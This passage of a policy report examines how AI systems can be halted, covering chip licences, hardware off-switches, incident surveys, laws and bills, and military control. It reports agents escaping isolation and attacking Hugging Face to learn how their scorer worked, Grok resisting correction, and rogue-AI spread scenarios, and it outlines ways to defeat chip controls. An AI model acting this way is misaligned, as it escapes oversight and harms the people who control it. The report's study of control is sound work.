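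CNAS estimated that leading firms could secure the hardware in 18 months to four years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace older ones in frontier AI development. Changing the firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip, would be faster. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) aimed for a design that companies could deploy within a year, ideally on chips they had already sold. But firmware is easier to defeat, because an attacker holding the chip can sometimes disturb its voltage and make a signature check pass when it should fail.

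### When the licence service is the target

If an attack destroys the licence service or cuts it off, every chip that depends on it can run only until its allowance is used up. The runaway agent then stops, but so does lawful computing for hospitals, banks and the emergency services. An enemy who couldn't damage a well-defended data centre could shut it down by attacking the licence service instead. One service might supply data centres in many countries, so its loss would be a common-cause failure affecting all of them.

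Petrie suggests issuing licences that last for days, and planning emergency ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. A licence is valid however it arrives, so a data centre doesn't need an internet connection to receive one.

The timing of renewals matters as much as the length of the licence. Suppose each chip has a seven-day licence and renews it only on the last day, with renewals spread evenly over the week. A two-day outage would then stop about two-sevenths of the chips. If every chip topped up to seven days daily, none would stop in the first six days of an outage, but a runaway agent could also keep running for those six days. Longer licences would give such an agent more time. Petrie and Aarne note that a device with a three-month licence could run for three months without applying a change in the rules.

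In Petrie's design, a power cut ends the grace period, because the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip restarts. A data centre that lost power in an air raid would need new licences for every chip when its links were most likely to be down. The 2024 firmware design could store several unused licences in memory that survives a restart. Storing them would help an honest operator recover, but would also let an unwanted program start again.

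The signing key is an even more valuable target. An attacker could steal it and issue unlimited licences, defeating the off-switch, or destroy every copy and disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, which protects against destruction but gives a thief more places to try. The chip checks signatures against a key wired into its circuits, so the issuer presumably couldn't replace a stolen key on chips already in use. Giving each batch of chips a different key would at least limit the damage.

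Requiring several signatures helps with both theft and loss. Suppose five governments each hold a key:

| Signatures needed | Keys the system can lose and still renew licences | Keys a thief can steal without being able to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Four | None |
| Any three | Two | Two |
| All five | None | Four |

Petrie and Aarne propose the same kind of requirement for updates to the chip's rules, so that no single party can impose excessive restrictions. Without it, someone who stole one update key might be able to stop the chips as well as keep them running.

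A government can also withhold its signature on purpose, which has the same effect as losing the key. If three of the five governments were at war with the country that housed the chips, they could switch off its data centres without breaking into anything. Ansari considers this political leverage the main objection to remote disabling.

### The chipmakers' objection

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that built-in off-switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA makes the H100, and its chips also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. The company says its chips have no off-switches and that no single central control should ever be able to shut a system down. The post compares off-switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers found fundamental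 flaws in the device.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the best-known reply to NVIDIA's objections to off-switches, defends a US bill that would require companies to verify where their advanced chips are. The campaign group points out that the bill explicitly does not require a kill switch. The group adds that, like NVIDIA, it doesn't want one, so its reply doesn't answer the objections.

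CNAS defends licences by arguing that they need no secret monitoring or hidden access, and that they belong mainly on data-centre chips, which would exempt most of the scanners and radar. In December, CNAS (2024) added that on-chip controls can be good or bad, and gave the security module in Apple's phones and laptops as a good example. Openness is a convincing answer to the fear of a secret back door, but a weaker answer to the fear of a single point of failure. Petrie's design has thousands of blocks, so no one circuit on the chip is decisive, but all the blocks depend on the same keys and licence service. NVIDIA profits from selling chips without such limits, but its objection is still strong when applied to the licence service.

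Petrie and colleagues suggest a compromise called a baseline ruleset. When its licence lapsed, a chip would be limited to a short list of permitted uses, such as computing in small clusters or running a particular approved model with its safeguards on. This degraded mode would let a hospital's approved software keep working through a long outage. However, nobody could reliably correct the list later, even if an approved model turned out to be dangerous.

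Under the baseline ruleset, the water company's agent might keep ordering chemicals after the licence expired, because it probably runs on a popular commercial model, the kind that would be on the approved list. Without the list, expiry would stop the agent but also cut off every other customer using the same chips. Chip licences therefore seem better suited to halting the training of new models than to stopping one company's agent.

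### What analysis can find before a trial

Engineers who design aircraft and nuclear plants look for dangerous gaps in a system of controls before anyone builds it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three of these engineers' methods to a model of a typical AI company that uses its own coding agents. The model is based on public safety policies, laws and research.

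One of the methods, STPA, starts from losses that the company can't accept, such as losing control of its own code. Analysts list the hazards that could lead to each loss, then state the opposite of each hazard as a requirement. For example, the hazard "safeguards do not match the model's abilities" becomes a requirement that they always match. A second level of requirements covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway.

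For the water company, one hazard is that the works can't run without the agent. The first requirement is therefore that the works must never come to depend on the agent so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. A second-level requirement is that if a stop order fails, staff must have another way to cut the agent off that doesn't use the failed equipment. The first requirement rules out some popular ways of saving money, such as dismissing everyone who knows how to run the pumps by hand.

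Carlucci and colleagues found gaps of this kind in public documents, without running any experiment. The documents named someone who could widen the AI's use, but no one with the authority to pause or restrict it. The researchers also questioned whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes was short enough, given how fast agents act. Their findings cover only published policies, and the companies may well have filled these gaps internally.

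A design study can establish whether a plan is complete and consistent, and whether its numbers add up. It can show that nobody is responsible for a step, that two safeguards share a key, or that a licence runs out before a courier could deliver the next one, but not that people will follow the plan or that the hardware will resist attack. Ansari notes that Intel's SGX, a feature meant to protect programs even from the computer's owner, proved to have a series of flaws once it was in use. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts can also draw different lists of hazards from the same documents. A chip design or a list of requirements is therefore a good guide to what a trial should test, and CNAS, like Petrie and Aarne, calls for experts to try to break the hardware before anyone relies on it.

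### Proposals for stopping AI on a large scale

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 measures that governments could use to halt or restrict AI in an emergency that no single company could stop. They see no technical obstacle to 15 of them, including inspecting data centres and tracking chip shipments. Eight others, including controls built into chips, lack even working prototypes. The ratings cover only technology, so a measure can count as ready even if no official has the legal power to use it.

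Gruetzemacher's incident framework sorts responses by how much damage they do. The mildest responses affect a single site at most, the next disrupt networks and whole cloud regions, and the most extreme shut down electricity and industrial production. Gruetzemacher also summarises Michael Vermeer's 2025 RAND study of global options against a rogue AI, one that acts against its operators and resists control.

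| Option | Stated feasibility | Stated side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the data centres that run the AI | Relatively straightforward if the AI is only in data centres, according to Barnett and colleagues | Limited for one site, but serious for whole cloud regions |
| Cut or divide networks | A complete worldwide shutdown would be particularly difficult, and a partial one probably wouldn't stop the AI spreading | Possible collapse of supply chains |
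| Release an AI to hunt the rogue one, or programs to compete with it for computing power | Hypothetical, and Vermeer is unsure the competing programs could keep up | The hunter would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting |
| Cut power over a wide area or disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Unclear whether it would stop an AI that had spread to personal computers | Loss of medical care, food and water, possibly for billions of people |

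The options with greater side effects are also less certain to work. Switching off data centres is the most feasible and least harmful option, but it works only before the AI has spread. This is a strong argument for making early, local stops easy to order, even if this leads to some false alarms.

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. Stock exchanges already use such breakers to halt trading when prices fall too quickly. If someone tampers with a breaker, it should disconnect the AI by default. An enemy could therefore stop the service by tampering with the breaker, a weakness shared with other fail-safe designs. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for the most extreme shutdowns, because a false alarm would do too much harm.

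The framework suggests that the people who control power and other infrastructure might need standing procedures to shut it down without orders if leaders couldn't reach them. This resembles the fail-deadly arrangements in nuclear command. Gruetzemacher raises it only for the most extreme emergencies. But in a war, an enemy could trigger a national blackout by cutting the telephones during a suspected AI incident. Any such procedure should require independent evidence of a rogue AI as well as loss of contact, just as Perimeter required signs of nuclear explosions.

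### Services that have to continue without the AI

A hospital, electricity grid or waterworks may depend so heavily on an AI that stopping the AI would endanger people. Perez proposes a manual stop that lets someone on site halt physical equipment whatever its software is doing. This protects people from a dangerous machine but doesn't keep the service running. At the waterworks, the hand-operated switch that disconnects the agent would also have to leave the pumps running on simpler controls.

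The fallback must work without AI. A crew with a printed schedule can manage slow work such as filling a tank, but a grid changes too fast for people to control by hand, so it needs automatic equipment that follows fixed rules. Grids already have some, such as devices that disconnect part of the system when its frequency moves too far from normal. Fixed rules are cruder than a good AI, so the grid company would probably have to keep more spare generating capacity running to stay equally safe.

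Staff are likely to be a large part of the cost. Suppose the agent lets a waterworks run with two people on each shift instead of five. Covering every hour of the week takes about five crews, so keeping enough people to run the works by hand means employing 15 more than are needed when the agent is working. Several waterworks could save money by sharing one reserve crew. That works if one agent fails, but not if an attack forces all the waterworks to switch to manual operation on the same night.

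A fallback can also offer less than the normal service, but the plan for it should include how long it can last. If a hospital's doctors can read 600 scans a day with AI and only 400 without it, the backlog grows by 200 scans a day during an outage. The hospital can decide beforehand which scans are urgent and which can safely wait a week, but after five days the backlog would be 1,000 scans, and the doctors would need the AI back or help from another hospital.

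Spending on fallbacks makes people more likely to use an override. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more willing to order a shutdown if they expect its harm to be manageable, and prioritizes food, medicines and backup power. A night engineer will probably also hesitate to stop a misbehaving agent if stopping it means cutting off a town's water.

Dependence can build up without anyone choosing it. Gruetzemacher describes a slow loss of control in which people come to rely on AI over several years and lose the skills to manage without it. The water company could detect this by switching the agent off for a full day every few months, on an ordinary weekday with extra staff ready. If the works struggled, the company would know to hire or retrain people before giving the agent more to do.

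## Surveys of AI incidents and of the law on stopping AI

A fallback makes it easier to stop an agent, but someone still needs the authority and means to stop it. Perez, a law professor in Israel, examined how often anyone has stopped a harmful AI system and what the law requires.

### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his categories, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. Each model worked from the database's summary of an incident and up to eight reports about it, without access to the other model's answers. The models classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether it could have been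 stopped. Perez resolved some disagreements himself and settled the rest by rules he had fixed beforehand. If no rule applied, he took the answer less favourable to his argument.

Excluding the 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm leaves 1,213. Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of these, about 80%. Perez defines a stop strictly. For example, in 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already over.

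Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. All of these institutions need available staff and working communications, and courts also need time to hear evidence. An attack would therefore disrupt the methods that have stopped AI systems most often.

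### Missing authority and missing means

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technology for it. No incident was coded as impossible to stop even in principle.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
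|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Perez gives COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, as one example of missing authority. It was publicly known to be inaccurate and racially skewed, and switching it off would have been easy, but the courts that heard challenges let its use continue and no other body was set up to suspend it. The Tesla that drove under a lorry in 2016 while steering itself is an example of missing technology, because no system then available could have recognised the danger in time.

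Systems that act on their own resemble the physical cases. In 30 of the 35 incidents where such a system lacked a possible stop, the technology was missing. On this evidence, whether the water company's pump cut-off works is a more pressing concern than who may use it. For the chemical orders, which cause economic harm, the bigger problem may be that nobody at the supplier or the model's developer has a duty to act when the engineer calls. But 15 of those 30 systems were vehicles, eight were robots, and only six were software agents like the water company's, which is far too few for a firm conclusion.

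Systems that acted on their own were also stopped more often (32%) than the least autonomous ones (18%). Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. He found only two systems that resisted a stop: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

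### What the incident figures can't show

The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and corrected their answer in five.

The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classified harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases of missing authority. A reader who thinks the real obstacle is that no filter can reliably catch deepfakes would not count many of those cases as missing authority. The rule matters much less for physical harm, which is more relevant to infrastructure.

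Like other public records, the database misses most malfunctions that were stopped without attracting attention, so the share of all AI malfunctions that go unstopped is probably lower than 80%.

The cases come overwhelmingly from peacetime, which is their most important limitation. A few involve missile-defence systems, but most are deepfakes, fraud, biased scoring and similar harms in places with working power and telephones. Perez's categories separate missing authority from missing technology, and neither describes an operator who had both until an attack cut the connection to the system. The figures can't be adjusted to estimate how often attempts to stop a system would fail in a war, but they suggest that many operators would begin a war without a reliable way to stop their systems.

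### Two stops in the summer of 2026

Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. A version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

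The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards but published no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method.

The order worked quickly because one company controlled access to the models and chose to comply. But it also took away a tool that the cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers were using to protect their systems, a loss that would be serious during an attack. A company that wants to be able to cut off only some users has to build that ability beforehand.

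The escape of OpenAI's agents in July was harder to contain because Hugging Face, the company under attack, had no control over them. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up. Investigators from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how the program that scored them worked.

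Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents could stop the intrusion without knowing its source because the company controlled the systems under attack. A chemical supplier could likewise refuse the water company's orders without knowing whether a faulty agent or a thief had placed them. Stopping an agent this way protects only the party that does it, and the agent can still try elsewhere.

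Both stops took place over working networks. Anthropic could reach its own servers, and Hugging Face's staff could see the intrusion and respond to it. The two cases are good evidence that companies can act fast when they have to, but they don't show whether a company could do so after losing its network links, power or staff.

### Forty instruments, seven duties to stop

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies written specifically for AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible.

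| Instrument | Who can order or must carry out the stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The user organisation suspends its own use; regulators can take a system off the market | The user organisation has reason to see a risk, or a regulator finds one |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
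| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a violation | After an investigation |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers stop illegal content; regulators suspend the service | Illegal content, or a serious or uncorrected breach |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | Providers limit or stop the service; regulators can order a stop | A major security threat, or a serious or uncorrected breach |
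| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI content |

Only the EU act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a running AI system. The other laws mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no provision on halting a system. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include commitments to delay or withhold models, but none provides for halting a model that is running.

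None of the forty instruments covers the servers an agent runs on, their chips or their power supply, which usually belong to other companies. The water company could ask a cloud provider to shut down a server, and their contract might give it the right to do so, but Perez found no AI law that would require the provider to help. The instruments also have no rules on the order in which several companies should act, or on who may allow the system to restart.

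Voluntary cooperation can fill part of this gap. After the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, security firms, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". In a war, some of the companies may be in enemy territory, or too busy repairing their own systems to answer.

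The survey leaves out laws on activities that merely use AI. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving, for example, came from a vehicle regulator. Sector regulators may therefore have more power to stop AI than the count of seven suggests, particularly over equipment they already license. The gap in legal powers is widest for general-purpose agents, which don't belong to any one sector.

Perez proposes an emergency power to order the interruption of a specified activity. The orders would go to cloud providers, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests, and each would expire after a short time unless officials renewed it. All the companies involved would agree on a plan before the agent went into service. The regulator would also need a plan for working without the systems it might have to stop. Perez accepts that an impostor could imitate more people if more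 people had the power to stop a system, so each order would need authentication.

He would also delay some actions that nobody can undo, such as large payments, so that a person has time to intervene. The water company could hold chemical orders for an hour before sending them. An unusually large order should lapse unless someone approves it, in case the engineer is cut off and can't intervene.

### The EU's "stop" button

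The EU AI Act has the most explicit rule on stopping AI. High-risk systems must let a human overseer interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" so that they "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must build in this stop function and the organisation using the system assigns the overseer, but no public authority can operate the stop function itself.

The act doesn't define "safe state". At the waterworks, one engineer might take it to mean that all pumps are off, and another that they keep running on the last approved schedule. Perez points out that for an AI agent, what counts as a safe state also depends on where the halt took effect and what was preserved. An agent that has stopped producing instructions isn't in a safe state if a pump is still carrying out the last one.

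Another article allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so such plans are permitted but not required. It also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change the systems' behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. This requirement covers tampering with the agent better than it covers an attack that only cuts the engineer's connection to it.

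The act's duties to report problems would also be slow in a crisis. A provider has up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, ten if someone has died and two in the gravest categories. These deadlines suit an investigation, but an engineer trying to stop an agent needs an answer in minutes. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Two proposals and the command channel

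Two legislative proposals from 2026 would go further, and they differ most in how they treat the command channel. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. In Britain, a group of MPs proposed amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, published in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in one.

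| | H.R. 9917 | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | The company that offers the model | The data centre's operator |
| What allows an order | An incident has already occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related breach poses a catastrophic risk |
| Command channel | No requirement | Secure channels for the minister's orders |
| Practice | No requirement | Regular emergency exercises |
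| Confirmation | The company confirms, then officials check by audit, remote data or inspection | No specific requirement |
| Restart | No conditions | Incident report and preventive measures first |

H.R. 9917 does not require a secure or redundant channel for shutdown orders. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security should consider requiring backup systems for services that depend on the AI. A backup for a waterworks' AI agent could keep the pumps running after a shutdown, but it wouldn't help the shutdown order get through. The department might add a channel requirement when it writes the detailed rules, or recommend one in the voluntary standards that the bill requires it to publish.

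The bill's emergency power seems to cover an enemy blocking a lawful order to shut down an AI system. The incidents that allow an emergency order include "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a system, and the clause isn't limited to interference by the AI. The secretary could respond with another order, but nothing in the bill makes it more likely to arrive than the blocked one. Before issuing it, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the bill doesn't provide for an attack that makes either of them unreachable.

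The bill is stronger on confirmation. Officials must verify compliance, which can include inspecting the site, and an inspection would still be possible with the network down. A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order.

The bill's sponsors present it as a response to both of that summer's stops. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. But the bill's emergency power might not have covered the June case, because its list of incidents includes interference with a shutdown, major harm, concealment by the AI and loss of control, but not a known way around a model's safeguards. The July escape fits the list better, although OpenAI could argue that it began in a structured test, which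 the bill excludes.

NC12 would require data centres to have secure channels for receiving a stop order, the equipment to carry it out and regular practice in doing both. If officials suspected an operator of breaking these rules, the government could also close the premises or turn off the systems itself, which offers a physical way to stop them when the network fails. But a channel that is secure against forgery may still depend on a single cable, so regulations would also have to require a second route. The minister's channel also wouldn't help the water company's engineer, who has no power to use it.

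The amendment has another gap in wartime, because it applies only when an AI system has caused or contributed to a breach of important networks. If a missile cut an operator's contact with an agent that was still behaving normally, the minister couldn't act until the agent was involved in a breach. The data centre in the water company's case is also 3,000 kilometres away, probably beyond the reach of any order from the company's own government.

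### Britain's refusal and the state of both bills

The Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote NC12, and eleven others sponsored it, including two Conservatives. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes it as a power for large-scale emergencies. By early September, members of the House of Lords were also calling for emergency shutdown powers, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In that article, the other half of the problem is British firms' dependence on foreign technology.

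The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. According to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". This is true of AI in general, since many of the models that British firms use run abroad. It is a weaker answer to NC12, which would have let a minister shut down a particular data centre or system. Even if the minister couldn't stop every copy of a model, this power might still stop the copy doing the damage. A better argument for refusing would be that an enemy could also use the minister's shutdown channel to turn off a data centre, or that a shutdown would harm the services that depend on the data centre.

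On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment meant to help officials learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details would be settled by later regulations and consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is more critical, saying the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspectors could discover before an emergency that a company has no working way to stop its model, but inspections don't stop a model that is already causing harm.

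On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His government therefore supports this principle, but it opposes the shutdown power that some MPs and peers wanted as a last resort.

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The British bill was still before Parliament when the government tabled its October clause. The House of Commons had not considered NC12 by 3 June, and the amendment has little chance without the government's support. According to U.S. congressional records, H.R. 9917 was introduced on 23 July, and Perez reports that it went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. It had not become law by October, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

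### Who should hold the off-switch for military AI

A company's power to switch off its product becomes a military question when the customer is an army. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which was using Anthropic's models on classified networks, wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that attack with no human involved. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations and declared it a supply-chain risk. In a court filing that March, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable its model or change the model's behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits.

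Anthropic rejected this account. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement in February that military decisions belong to the government and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He also argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Another executive said in a sworn statement that Anthropic could not remotely shut off the military's copies of its models. He said that its staff could not access those copies and that any update needed approval from both the government and the cloud provider.

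The two sides therefore disagreed partly about whether Anthropic was able to interrupt an operation at all. If the executive was right, the government's fear of a sudden shutdown was misplaced, but Anthropic also couldn't help stop its model if it misbehaved on a classified network. The military would have to notice the fault and halt the system itself.

The case for military control is strongest during an operation, because a commander can see what a shutdown would do to the people depending on the system, which a distant company usually can't. A remote off switch would also give an enemy another target, since anyone who stole the company's credentials could disable the army's AI. The restrictions on Starlink terminals in Ukraine show that a supplier's power to cut off service can matter in a war, although in that case the supplier and the Ukrainian government acted together.

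One argument for giving the developer some role is that it sees how its model behaves for many customers, and may discover a dangerous fault or a tampered version before any one army does. Another is that a commander who relies on the system may be reluctant to switch it off. Neither argument requires a remote switch, because the developer could warn the military and leave the decision to the commander. A warning would work for a technical fault but would not settle a dispute about whether a use is acceptable. Anthropic sought to settle that dispute in the contract, before any operation began.

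In June the government was the one that wanted Anthropic's models turned off, and the company objected. Perez reports that Anthropic still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A process like that takes time, so officials and companies would have to agree in peacetime on what evidence justifies an immediate stop.

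A workable division of responsibility would let commanders switch off the copies of an AI system they use, and require the developer to report faults and supply corrected versions. Those fault reports would need the same protection against forgery and blocking as stop orders.
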